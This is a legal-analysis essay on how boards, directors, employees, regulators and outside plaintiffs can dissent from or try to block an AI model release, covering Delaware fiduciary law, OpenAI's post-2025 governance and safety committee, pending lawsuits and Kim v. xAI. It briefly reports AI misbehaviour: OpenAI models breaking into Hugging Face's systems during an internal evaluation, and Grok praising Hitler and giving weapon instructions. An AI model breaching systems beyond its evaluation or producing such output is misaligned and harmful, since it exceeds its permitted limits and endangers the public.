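The stockholders' meeting is the most instructive of the four because it probably did cost the company money. Littelfuse had been considering a further investment of $10 million to $15 million, and Dickinson dropped the idea after watching Michael attack management. Noble still treated the attack as ordinary debate among stockholders. He wrote that a majority may not muzzle a fellow director because it dislikes what she says, and that criticizing the majority is not the same as criticizing the company. A dissenter may also take her concerns to other stockholders, but internal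 disagreement does not generally entitle her to release confidential information.

Michael said that he wanted a more independent board, and the judge accepted that this was part of his motive. The judge still found him disloyal, because a director who foresees serious harm to the company and tries to bring it about is disloyal even with good intentions. The judge added, "It might not matter if his actions were completely altruistic." A director who opposes a dangerous model will usually have better motives than Michael had, but on this reasoning good motives are not a defence.

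Suppose a director of an AI developer loses a vote on releasing a model. She may call the large stockholders, tell them she thinks the release is reckless, and ask them to elect a different board. If she sends them the unpublished test results, she has probably broken her duty of confidentiality. If she asks the company's main supplier of computing power to cut the company off until the board gives in, her conduct is close to Michael's, especially if the company could not survive the interruption.

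The harder cases involve losses that the company can bear. Michael described his strategy as short-term pain for long-term gain, and Noble agreed that a loyal director may support such a policy. He did not say at what point it becomes disloyal, because Michael had risked the company's existence, which was disloyal by any reasonable test. A director can safely argue in the boardroom for a delay that would cost a rich developer a year's profit. It is less clear whether she could lawfully try to force the delay by discouraging a lender the company could do without.

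### No damages, and a judgment that no longer stands

The company won its loyalty claim but recovered almost nothing. It claimed that Michael had caused it to lose the larger investment in December, and had let Littelfuse get better terms when it invested $10 million the following April. Noble attributed the first loss mainly to the permitted quarrel. On the second, he found that by April Littelfuse had worked out for itself how weak the company's position was.

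The judge also refused to make Michael pay the company's legal fees. In American courts each side normally pays its own. A judge may make an exception when a director has been disloyal, but Michael had done little harm and had not acted mainly in bad faith. The judge added that a majority could use the threat of such an award to silence an annoying colleague. Michael had to pay only the court costs, which Delaware Litigation's *No damages proven for breach of fiduciary duty by director* (2012) describes as nominal.

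The company had also asked the court to remove Michael from the board. Delaware directors cannot remove one another, a power that normally belongs to the stockholders. Potter Anderson's *Shocking Technologies, Inc. v. Michael* reports that the court dismissed the request in April 2012 without deciding whether it had any general power to remove a director. Section 225(c) of the corporation law allows the court to do so only after a criminal conviction or an earlier judgment of disloyalty. The company must then show in a second lawsuit that the director did not act in good faith and that removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm. The finding that Michael had not acted mainly in bad faith would have made such a lawsuit difficult.

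On 29 May 2015 the Court of Chancery vacated, or set aside, its ruling against Michael, as Delaware Litigation notes in an update. Justia's *Delaware Court of Chancery Decisions 2015* lists a decision in the case on that date. The court acted under its own Rule 60, so this was not a reversal on appeal. Fox Rothschild's *Court Vacates Memorandum Opinion Under Rule 60(b)* (2015), published two days later and apparently about this case, explains that a party can ask for such an order in the interests of justice when events beyond its control intervene.

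Lawyers should therefore cite the 2012 ruling only as an example of an experienced judge's reasoning, not as a binding judgment. Its main rules come from older decisions, such as *Guth v. Loft* (1939), which the 2015 order did not affect. Noble's remarks about the freedom to dissent have less legal support, and a dissenting director would be unwise to rely on them alone.

### Putting dissent on the record

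An outvoted director's simplest option is to have the minutes record the no vote. Many American states presume that a director who attends a meeting agreed to its decisions unless the minutes record a dissent or abstention, or the director promptly sends written notice of one. Delaware has no such general presumption, but section 174 makes directors personally liable for unlawful dividends and share purchases and exempts any director who had a dissent entered in the minutes.

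A recorded dissent also helps if someone later sues the board, because Delaware courts judge each director's conduct separately. In *Emerging Communications* (2004), a buyout paid shareholders $10.25 a share for stock that the Court of Chancery valued at $38.05. The court held one director, Salvatore Muoio, liable largely because he specialized in the industry's finances and had reason to know the price was unfair, yet voted for the buyout. A director with a background in machine learning who privately thinks a model is unsafe but votes to release it to avoid conflict could face a similar argument, although exculpation would protect her if she had merely been careless.

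The dissent should state reasons. "Ms Smith voted against" proves little, but two sentences recording that the evaluators had not finished testing the model and that she asked for a three-week delay prove what the other directors knew. The company secretary usually drafts the minutes and the board approves them by majority vote, so the majority can shorten her objection or leave out her reasons. She can guard against this by sending the chair and the secretary a written statement before the meeting and asking them to circulate it with the board papers.

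The form of that statement matters more since March 2025, when Delaware narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records. A stockholder with a proper purpose can now generally see a defined set of formal documents, including board minutes and materials given to directors for their decisions. A private email to a colleague is much harder to obtain. A memo in the board papers may therefore reach a stockholder investigating the board, even though the director who wrote it could not hand it over herself.

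### Refusing written consent

Boards often act by written consent instead of meeting. Every director must sign, so a director who is emailed a resolution approving a model's release can block it by declining to sign.

The majority must then hold a meeting. The dissenter can ask the safety staff to attend, question the executives and try to change a colleague's mind, and the minutes will record the vote. She also gets whatever notice the bylaws require. In 2023 OpenAI's bylaws required 48 hours, which is short but long enough to read a test report.

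The majority can easily get around her refusal to sign. It can hold the meeting by video as soon as the notice period ends and outvote her, or it can delegate the matter to a committee she does not sit on, which can then act by the written consent of its own members. Her refusal also does not help if the chief executive has authority to release the model without asking the board.

A director who wants the board to discuss a release that management has not put before it may need the power to call a meeting. The bylaws specify who has this power, often the chair, the chief executive or some number of directors. Michael's first request for a special board meeting failed. He could call a stockholder meeting only because he and his fund held shares, and an independent director of an AI developer may not own enough shares to do the same.

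### Inspecting the company's records

Section 220(d) of the corporation law gives every director the right to examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position. If the company refuses, the director can sue in the Court of Chancery, where the company must prove that her purpose is improper. Stockholders, by contrast, have to establish a proper purpose themselves.

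A director's job includes deciding how to vote on a model's release and checking whether management followed the safety framework the board approved. A director could ask for the full evaluation reports behind a two-page summary, or for records of incidents during testing. A court may attach conditions to access to protect confidential material. It may also refuse access if the company shows that the director wants the documents for a competitor or to damage the business.

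A director's right to information covers the company's records, not everything her colleagues write. In *Chammas v. NavLink* (2016), directors who suspected their colleagues of settling matters before board meetings asked for those colleagues' private communications. The Court of Chancery refused. Directors may talk to each other before they meet, and their messages are not automatically company records. An AI developer's board majority can therefore agree its position in private, as long as it does not withhold the evidence from the minority.

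Inspection is particularly valuable because a director has few other ways to use the courts. She cannot sue on the company's behalf merely because she is a director. If the documents show that executives hid a failed test, she can take the evidence to the board and ask it to reconsider. Colleagues who voted on false information may well change their minds.

### Legal advice to the board, and a lawyer of one's own

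Boards often ask lawyers whether a planned release would break the law. Attorney–client privilege keeps that advice from outsiders, and a majority might try to keep it from a dissenting director too. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the directors of Morgans Hotel Group withheld information about a planned recapitalization from a fellow director, Jason Kalisman, claiming that part of it was privileged. Vice Chancellor Laster ordered the company to produce it. When a lawyer advises the board, every director is a client, so the majority cannot assert the privilege against one of them.

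A board can limit this right in three main ways. The directors can agree in advance to restrict access. The board can openly set up a committee with its own lawyer and leave the dissenter off it. It can also restrict access once the dissenter and the company are so clearly opposed that she can no longer reasonably expect the board's lawyer to act for her as well. Morris James, a Delaware law firm, says a majority may withhold legal advice "not very often", and mentions a further exception for a director with a proven improper purpose.

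Under the third limit, a director who threatens to sue unless the board delays a release gives the majority a reason to hire new lawyers and withhold their advice from her. She is better off reading the existing advice before making such a threat.

She may also need her own lawyer, because the company's lawyer represents the company, not her. Shocking's outside counsel, Michael Danaher, had cautioned Michael at a board meeting about his conduct and urged him not to talk separately to the company's strategic investors. At trial, Danaher and four other witnesses testified that Michael had said he would put his own interests ahead of the company's. Michael denied it, but Noble believed the witnesses and relied on Danaher in particular.

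A director who consults her own lawyer can discuss whether to resign or go to a regulator without the rest of the board finding out, but she will normally have to pay for the advice herself. Most large companies promise to cover directors' costs if someone sues them over their work on the board, and often to advance the money as the case proceeds, but these promises do not usually cover advice on opposing the majority. The board can agree to pay for independent advice, and a director who expects disagreements over safety would be wise to negotiate this before she joins.

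### Confidentiality and reports to a regulator

A director's duty of confidentiality comes mainly from the duty of loyalty. It applies even if she never signed a confidentiality agreement, and it covers what she learns through her position, including test results, security weaknesses and the board's discussions. Many companies also have a written policy that forbids directors to speak to the press without permission.

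A director has some room to share information with the stockholder that put her on the board. In *Kalisman*, Laster wrote that when everyone understands a director to be a particular stockholder's representative, that stockholder is generally entitled to the same information as the director. A director elected by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust might use this rule to show its trustees the evidence behind her concerns. But it is unsettled whether she is the trust's representative in this sense or an independent director whom the trust merely chose. At a listed company, giving market-sensitive information to a stockholder who might trade on it could also lead to an insider-trading case.

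Reporting to a regulator differs from what Michael did, which was to give information to a company negotiating against his own, for use in that negotiation. Morris James also points out that the information did not concern any wrongdoing, which limits how far the case can guide later courts. A director who tells a public authority in confidence that her company is breaking a safety law is not trying to win better terms for anyone. She can also argue that a company has no legitimate interest in concealing a crime, since directors may not knowingly cause it to break the law.

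That is a good argument, but not a settled rule. No provision of Delaware's corporation law expressly allows a director to report confidential matters to a regulator. The federal rule against impeding reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects directors as well as staff, but only when they report possible breaches of securities law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also covers directors, but it gives immunity from claims under trade secret law and does not mention claims for breach of fiduciary duty. A company could still try to punish a director for a report by suing her for disloyalty.

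Her position is strongest if she first raises the matter with the board, reports a suspected violation rather than a lawful decision she dislikes, and discloses only what the regulator needs. She should leave out the company's legal advice, because the privilege belongs to the company and one director cannot waive it. If the decision is dangerous but lawful, she cannot use the argument from illegality, and a court could treat her report as the release of confidential information in an internal disagreement.

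American whistleblower statutes offer little protection to an outside director, while European law covers board members who report certain breaches. In Delaware, the colleagues a director reports cannot remove her from the board, although the stockholders who elected her can.

### Resigning from the board

A director may resign at any time by giving the company written or electronic notice. In *Frantz Manufacturing v. EAC Industries* (1985), a majority shareholder changed the bylaws so that the board could act only if every director attended and agreed. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the change and remarked that directors are free to resign.

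A director who resigns after losing a vote gives up her vote on later decisions and her right to inspect records. Unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise, the remaining directors can usually choose her successor. She also remains answerable for what she did on the board. Two rulings from 2013 suggest that resigning could itself be a breach of duty in extreme circumstances.

The first concerned Puda Coal, a Delaware company whose business was in China. Stockholders alleged that its chairman, Ming Zhao, had transferred the operating subsidiary to himself, and that the independent directors had not noticed for well over a year. After the transfer came to light, those directors resigned and left the company under Zhao's control. Chancellor Leo Strine refused to dismiss the case against them. He told their lawyers that in some circumstances "running away does not immunize you". He was not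 sure that it was consistent with the directors' duties to quit without making the company sue Zhao, if they believed he had stolen its assets.

*Rich v. Chong*, decided two months later, involved Fuqi International, a jewellery company that also operated in China. Fuqi had found serious errors in its accounts and had transferred about $120 million to outside parties without a proper explanation. Independent directors began an investigation, but management did not pay the advisers they needed, and the directors resigned. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock let a stockholder's claim of failed oversight proceed. He found it troubling that independent directors would leave a company in the sole control of people who had harmed it.

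Both judges were ruling on motions to dismiss, at which a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. They allowed the claims of failed oversight to go ahead. Their comments on resignation were warnings, and neither held a director liable for leaving.

These warnings should not worry a director who resigns because her colleagues approved a lawful release that she considers too dangerous. She has argued her case and lost, and a functioning board still runs the company. The position would be closer to Puda Coal if the independent directors of an AI developer discovered that executives were falsifying safety tests, and all resigned at once without telling anyone what they had found. Before leaving, those directors should at least use their votes to start an investigation, stop the executives involved and preserve the evidence. If management prevents this, the directors should record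 the obstruction and take advice on going to a court or regulator while they still hold office.

### Making the reasons public: Item 5.02(a)

A director of a private company can leave without the public ever learning why. Companies that file reports with the SEC have to follow Form 8-K, the form on which American companies announce important events between their regular reports. Item 5.02(a) of the form applies when a director resigns, or refuses to stand again, because of a disagreement with the company about its operations, policies or practices. At least one executive officer must know of the disagreement. The process runs as follows:

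1. Within four business days of the resignation, the company files a report giving its date, the director's committee positions and a brief description of the disagreement.
2. If the director has written to the company about the circumstances of her departure, the company attaches that letter or email to the report.
3. The company gives her a copy of its account no later than the day it files it.
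4. She may reply with a letter saying whether she agrees with the account and, if not, where it is wrong.
5. The company files her reply within two business days of receiving it.

The rule gives a director who dissents over safety an unusual opportunity, because the company itself must publish her objection. A disagreement about whether to release a model or follow the company's safety framework concerns its operations or policies on any ordinary reading. The rule applies to listed American developers such as Alphabet and Meta. OpenAI was private in November 2023, so the rule did not require it to publish any objections from Toner and McCauley when they left its board.

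If a director resigns "for personal reasons" and tells no executive about the disagreement, the company need only report that she has left and when, under a separate part of the form. Companies often add that the departure did not result from any disagreement. A director who wants the real reason on file should state in her resignation letter that she is leaving because of a disagreement with the company, and say what the disagreement was about. She should assume the letter will become public, and leave out confidential test results and anything that would help someone misuse the model.

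Hewlett-Packard tried to read the rule narrowly in 2006. Its chair, Patricia Dunn, had ordered an investigation into which director was leaking information to journalists. At a board meeting on 18 May she reported that it was George Keyworth, and the majority voted to ask him to resign. Tom Perkins, a venture capitalist on the board, objected to how she had handled the matter and resigned on the spot. Investigators had obtained private phone records by impersonating the people they were investigating, and Perkins later learned that he had been one of their targets.

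Hewlett-Packard reported four days after the meeting that Perkins had left, but gave no reason. It considered his disagreement to be with Dunn personally and not with the company. It filed a report explaining why he had left only in September, after Perkins had pressed the matter.

In May 2007 the SEC issued an order finding that Hewlett-Packard had broken the disclosure rules. Perkins had objected to how the company investigated leaks and to the board's decision to ask a director to resign, and the SEC held that both objections concerned the company's operations, policies or practices. Hewlett-Packard agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it not to break the rules again and imposed no fine.

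The order prevents a company from treating a boardroom dispute over safety as a clash of personalities. But Perkins resigned in May, and investors did not learn why until September. In that time, an AI developer could release the disputed model and perhaps its successor. A company would find such a delay much harder to defend if the departing director put her reasons in writing on the day she left.

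## OpenAI since its 2025 restructuring: who can ask a court to stop a release

OpenAI restructured in October 2025, leaving its original charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of OpenAI Group. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the plan in court. They agreed not to, and in return OpenAI accepted conditions, several of which concern who may stop the release of a dangerous model.

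A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board now has the power to stop a release. A dissenter would need to go to court only if the committee or a majority of the directors let a release go ahead. She would first have to show that she has standing, the legal right to bring the claim, which very few people inside OpenAI clearly have.

### What OpenAI promised

The most detailed source is a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), dated 27 October. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments, which Attorney General Kathy Jennings made a condition of not objecting. These are the main terms on safety:

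| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Board seats | The Foundation has the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and may remove them, as long as it holds a special class of stock |
| Safety decisions | OpenAI Group's directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" apart from the mission |
| Approval | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions relating to safety and security |
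| Releases | The committee may require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems" |
| The committee's chair | Sits on the Foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's, whose meetings the chair may attend |

The rule on safety decisions in OpenAI's corporate charter is stricter than a public benefit corporation's usual balancing duty. A director who objects that a model is unsafe can tell her colleagues that the revenue lost by waiting is legally irrelevant. They may still answer that an early release serves the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

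The agreement does not define "safety and security", so a majority could treat a launch date as a commercial matter, and the ordinary balancing duty would then apply. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase, according to Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), a review of OpenAI's compliance by critics of the restructuring.

The committee can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. Its power over work inside the company is less clear, because the contract that sets out its approval right is not public. The committee oversees development as well as deployment, and the right may well cover training and testing. A power to halt only releases would not have prevented OpenAI's models from breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal evaluation in July 2026.

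### The committee's first year

Before the committee had a record under the new structure, observers disagreed about how much it would matter. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, expected the committee to have a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was illusory, because nothing showed that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

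Zico Kolter, the committee's chair and a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has since given some evidence against Weissman's view. He testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models" and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He said that OpenAI had not resisted. But the committee existed before the restructuring, and it is unclear from the published testimony when the delays occurred or how long they lasted. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the committee has also never had to enforce an order that management wanted to ignore.

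The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. It is unclear whether anyone told them about the earlier security failures that led to the Hugging Face attack. Kolter, the chair, is entitled to the safety information that OpenAI Group's directors receive, but that does not help if managers withhold a bad result from the directors too. An employee who suspects this could take the evidence to Kolter, who does not answer to those managers.

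In July 2026, OpenAI added David Vélez, chief executive of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY, to both of its boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both banks are OpenAI customers.

In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and later for the US government, to its board and safety committee. He is only a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board. The agreement gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve on the Foundation's board but not OpenAI Group's, and his appointment appears to meet that requirement a few weeks before the deadline.

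In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He is therefore a likely dissenter, but he has only one vote on the committee and cannot halt a release by himself.

### A director of OpenAI Group

In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court established that a person has no standing to sue on a company's behalf solely as a director. Richard Schoon, a director of the privately held Troy Corporation who owned no stock in it, had brought a derivative suit accusing his fellow directors of breaching their fiduciary duties. Courts had originally let stockholders bring such suits because directors who wronged the company might otherwise never have to answer for it. Since Troy's stockholders could still sue, the court saw no need to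 give directors the same right.

A director who owns stock can sue as a stockholder, subject to the limits described below. Other states give directors broader rights to sue. A New York statute, for example, lets a director sue colleagues for misconduct, but OpenAI Group's directors are bound by Delaware's rule.

A director whom the Foundation removes can go to court in her own right. Section 225 of Delaware's corporation law lets any director ask the Court of Chancery to decide whether the removal of a director or officer was valid. Altman could have used it after his removal in November 2023. The court hears these cases quickly, and while it decides, it can order the company not to do anything outside its ordinary business.

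Section 225 is of little use to a removed director who wants to stop a release. A temporary order in a section 225 case would probably not block one, because releasing models is ordinary business for OpenAI. The judge would decide whether the Foundation had followed the right procedure in removing her, not whether she was right about the model. If she won, she would return to a board that had already outvoted her.

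### A director of the Foundation

California gives the directors of its charities a much stronger right. Under section 5142 of the state's Corporations Code, a director or officer of a charity can sue to prevent or remedy a breach of charitable trust, which broadly means using the charity's assets against its purpose. The person suing must notify the attorney general, who may join the case.

The California Supreme Court strengthened this right in *Turner v. Victoria* (2023). Debra Turner, a director of the Conrad Prebys Foundation, sued her fellow directors, partly over a settlement with the founder's disinherited son. Her term then ended and the board did not re-elect her. The lower courts held that she lost standing when she left the board. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that otherwise directors accused of wrongdoing could end a case by getting rid of the colleague who brought it.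 A director who wants to use section 5142 would therefore do better to sue before she resigns.

It is uncertain whether section 5142 covers the OpenAI Foundation, which is based in San Francisco but incorporated in Delaware. That part of the code generally uses "corporation" to mean one formed under California law. Delaware law also normally governs disputes among the Foundation's directors, and the October 2025 agreement describes their duties of care and loyalty as duties under Delaware law.

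A Foundation director could reply that a charitable trust concerns property held for the public, not just relations among directors. OpenAI accepted in the agreement that the Foundation "operates and holds charitable assets in California". The agreement also cites state laws that apply to out-of-state charities with assets there. But those laws give power to the attorney general and do not mention suits by directors. The argument that section 5142 covers only Californian charities looks stronger, though a judge could reasonably disagree.

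Even if the section applied, she would have to connect the release to a misuse of the charity's assets, although OpenAI Group releases the models, not the Foundation. She might argue that her colleagues had allowed a dangerous release to protect the value of the Foundation's stake in the business, which Not For Private Gain put at close to $200 billion. The section also restricts a court's power to block a contract unless all the parties to it are in the case. If OpenAI had promised the model to a large customer such as Microsoft, she might have to sue Microsoft too.

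A director could also try to sue as a member of the Foundation, if its current bylaws make directors members. Delaware's court rules let a corporation's members, as well as its stockholders, bring derivative suits, and the bylaws that OpenAI's charity used in 2023 made the directors its only members. Her colleagues would object that she was using a technicality to get around *Schoon*, and it is hard to predict who would win.

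### Stockholders

Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, stockholders can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's balancing duty only if they own at least 2% of its shares between them. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need only the lesser of 2% of the shares and $2 million of stock.

In November 2026 OpenAI raised new money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. If all its shares are worth the same, the threshold for a suit is:

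2% × $1.25 trillion = $25 billion

A thousand employees pooling their shares would still need to hold an average of $25 million each to reach the threshold. The few holders who can reach it, such as the Foundation, Microsoft and SoftBank, have little reason to sue. The Foundation can replace the directors instead, and the investors bought their stakes hoping that OpenAI would sell its models.

If OpenAI listed its shares at the same valuation, the threshold would fall from $25 billion to $2 million, or 0.00016% of the company. Some employees could reach that alone. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports that OpenAI's share-based pay came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, enough to give 1,300 people $2 million each. Employees with less could combine their holdings. Unvested shares and unused options probably would not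 count, because the statute requires plaintiffs to own their shares.

Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but had not settled on a date, and that the company said some of its plans would be easier to carry out while private. Interfax-Ukraine reports that investors expect the listing in 2027. Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, is already listed. An employee with about 18,000 Anthropic shares could meet the threshold at the 19 November opening price of $111.50.

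Stockholders who meet the threshold must also satisfy the usual requirements of a derivative suit. They must have owned stock when the board made the decision, and they must either ask the board to act first or show that at least half of its directors could not consider the request impartially. If the release is a week away, they may not have time to gather the evidence.

Section 367's ownership threshold applies only to suits that enforce the balancing duty. A stockholder with a single share can still sue directors for knowingly breaking the law or ignoring warnings. She might also be able to enforce the rule that OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission in safety decisions. That rule replaces balancing, so she could argue that the threshold does not apply. The company would say she was relabelling a complaint about balancing to avoid the threshold.

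The 2% threshold also gives a dissenting director an argument against *Schoon*. The court in that case denied directors standing because stockholders could sue instead, but hardly anyone who might want to sue OpenAI Group owns the required $25 billion of its stock. The argument would probably fail, because Delaware's legislature set the threshold to limit these suits, and judges would hesitate to let directors avoid it.

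### The attorneys general

The attorneys general of Delaware and California do not need stock or a board seat to ask a court to stop a release. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of charities under state law, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state. The October 2025 agreement sends any dispute about its terms to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

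California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office had won concessions on safety and would not oppose the restructuring in court. The agreement preserves his other legal rights. He could ask a judge to enforce the agreement if, for example, OpenAI Group released a model that the committee had halted, or gave its own directors safety information that it withheld from Kolter.

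The attorney general would have much less to enforce, however, if a properly informed committee approved a dangerous release. The agreement protects the committee's authority and the basis on which directors decide, but does not require them to decide cautiously. The attorney general could still argue that the directors had betrayed the charity's purpose, but a court would probably defer to them unless he could prove bad faith or a conflict of interest.

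He may also hear about a release too late to ask a court to stop it, because OpenAI does not have to notify him beforehand. It must give him 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to certain changes, such as a change in who controls OpenAI Group, and advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. Its senior staff must also be available to meet his office every quarter, but a model can go from final tests to public release between two meetings.

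A dissenting director or employee could therefore help by telling the attorney general what the committee knew and when. In California, the attorney general can also let a private person bring a charity case under his supervision (relator status). This would solve a Foundation director's standing problem, but only if the attorney general agreed.

Other states have sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, which does not depend on its charitable origins. In September 2026 Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. By then a federal judge had returned the case to state court (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). In October eight more states sued, asking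 for an order to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

### What a plaintiff must prove

Someone with standing would normally ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks the release until the case is decided. In Delaware, the plaintiff must show that she is reasonably likely to win, that she faces harm that money could not later repair, and that waiting would hurt the company less than a release would hurt her. Other American courts use similar tests.

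A stockholder in a derivative suit asserts the company's rights, so even if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, she must show irreparable harm to OpenAI, such as legal liability or the loss of public trust. An attorney general can rely directly on harm to the public. A judge has more reason to intervene early if OpenAI plans to publish the model's weights, the numerical values that determine how the model works, because anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. If customers can use the model only through OpenAI's servers, the company can withdraw it later.

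The business judgment rule makes it hard for a plaintiff to show that she will probably win against directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest. OpenAI's mission-only rule improves her chances because it makes the directors' reasons a legal issue, and directors who knowingly disregard their company's charter lose the protection of the business judgment rule. An email in which a director urges colleagues to approve an unsafe model before the end of the quarter could be evidence that they considered money. But a well-advised board will record only mission-related reasons. The dissenting director may be the best witness to what her colleagues really discussed, although her duty of confidentiality makes it risky to volunteer this to a plaintiff.

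A private plaintiff may also have to post security to compensate the company if the judge later decides the injunction was a mistake. OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a judge estimated that a month's delay would cost the company only 1% of that month's revenue, the security would be about $33 million. An employee with $2 million of shares could sue but probably could not afford the security needed to stop the release. California exempts its attorney general from posting security.

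### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018, failed twice in court, on different grounds. He asked a federal court to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company while his lawsuit continued. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 because he had not shown that he was likely to win. He mainly claimed that OpenAI had broken the terms on which he gave it money, but the early emails he relied on did not clearly prove that such terms existed. The judge offered him an early trial instead.

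In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims on that ground. The dismissal removed an obstacle to a stock market listing for OpenAI (Fortune, 2026).

Musk lost because he sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and it does little to help or hinder a later plaintiff who makes that argument promptly. The 2025 ruling is a better guide to whether a court would stop a release. Musk was challenging the structure of the whole company and had years of correspondence as evidence, but the judge still considered that evidence too uncertain to justify an order before trial. A dissenter objecting to one model would have only days or weeks to assemble a case, and her main evidence might be a disputed forecast of what criminals would do with the model.

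### The nonprofits' attempt to freeze frontier development

Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, according to Atkins (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*. The plaintiffs, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, want a court order barring the companies from developing more advanced models. Both OpenAI's Foundation and OpenAI Group are defendants.

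The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts order businesses to stop unlawful or unfair practices. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a serious interference with the public's health, safety or comfort. Their evidence includes the Hugging Face attack and the executives' own warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

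This approach avoids much of the law that hampers insiders. The nonprofits do not need shares or board seats to sue, and the business judgment rule does not protect a company from claims by the public. But standing is still a problem, because private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. In a 2023 case brought by the California Medical Association against the insurer Aetna, the California Supreme Court held that an organization can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time and other resources to counter the practice. The nonprofits may be able to show that they spent money responding to AI dangers before they sued.

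The plaintiffs will probably find it harder to persuade a judge to freeze the work of five companies. California courts sometimes decline to decide complex economic policy under the Unfair Competition Law, and the companies can argue that only legislators should decide whether frontier development may continue. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* describes executives' support in October for an industry-wide slowdown. The plaintiffs could quote that support against the companies, but it does not amount to admitting that development is unlawful. A judge could more easily justify and supervise a narrower order, such as one requiring outside checks before a release.

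The suit had been filed only days before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and press reports had mentioned no ruling. If the companies fail to get it dismissed, the nonprofits can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. A confidentiality agreement does not excuse an employee from testifying when a court requires it. An employee who volunteers the same information beforehand takes a greater risk. A court may protect her job in some cases, but that would not stop the release.

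## Kim v. xAI: dismissal after safety warnings inside the company

Devin Kim, an engineer, says he lost his job at xAI because he kept telling his superiors that its chatbot, Grok, was unsafe. On 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing, he sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California state court. His case depends on a law that protects employees who report violations of law, but not those who report only that a product is dangerous. Kim therefore has to show that his safety warnings were also about violations of law.

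### What Kim alleges

Kim's account comes from *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed to start the case. No court has yet tested it. Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. In December xAI promoted him to lead its research tools, and he began reporting to Jimmy Ba, a co-founder. That month he complained to Ba and to Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, that the company put too few resources into safety. In January 2025 he warned that Grok could give people usable instructions for making bombs or biological weapons. In July he raised this again and proposed testing Grok more strictly for biological risks and training it to refuse dangerous questions.

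Kim says that Ba dismissed these concerns, telling colleagues that "AI safety is useless" and that AI would kill everyone anyway. Kim also says that Elon Musk expected xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, and that Ba ignored him.

In June 2025 Kim and Hendrycks began studying whether Grok was politically biased and treated racial groups differently. Kim told Ba Grok was biased. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and blamed outdated code and extremist posts by users, according to Mint's *Former xAI engineer claims he was fired for raising safety concerns*. Kim blames clumsy instructions xAI gave Grok to counter a supposed bias, instead of fixing the underlying problem.

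Kim then moved to the safety team full time. In August he sent the legal department a written report on racial discrimination in the model, and Ba received a copy. He presented his findings to Lily Lim, the head of legal, and later to Musk. He updated Musk again on Friday 12 September. On Monday 15 September Ba told him that the safety project was "not working out" and dismissed him. Kim and Hendrycks had planned to present their work to xAI's leaders that week.

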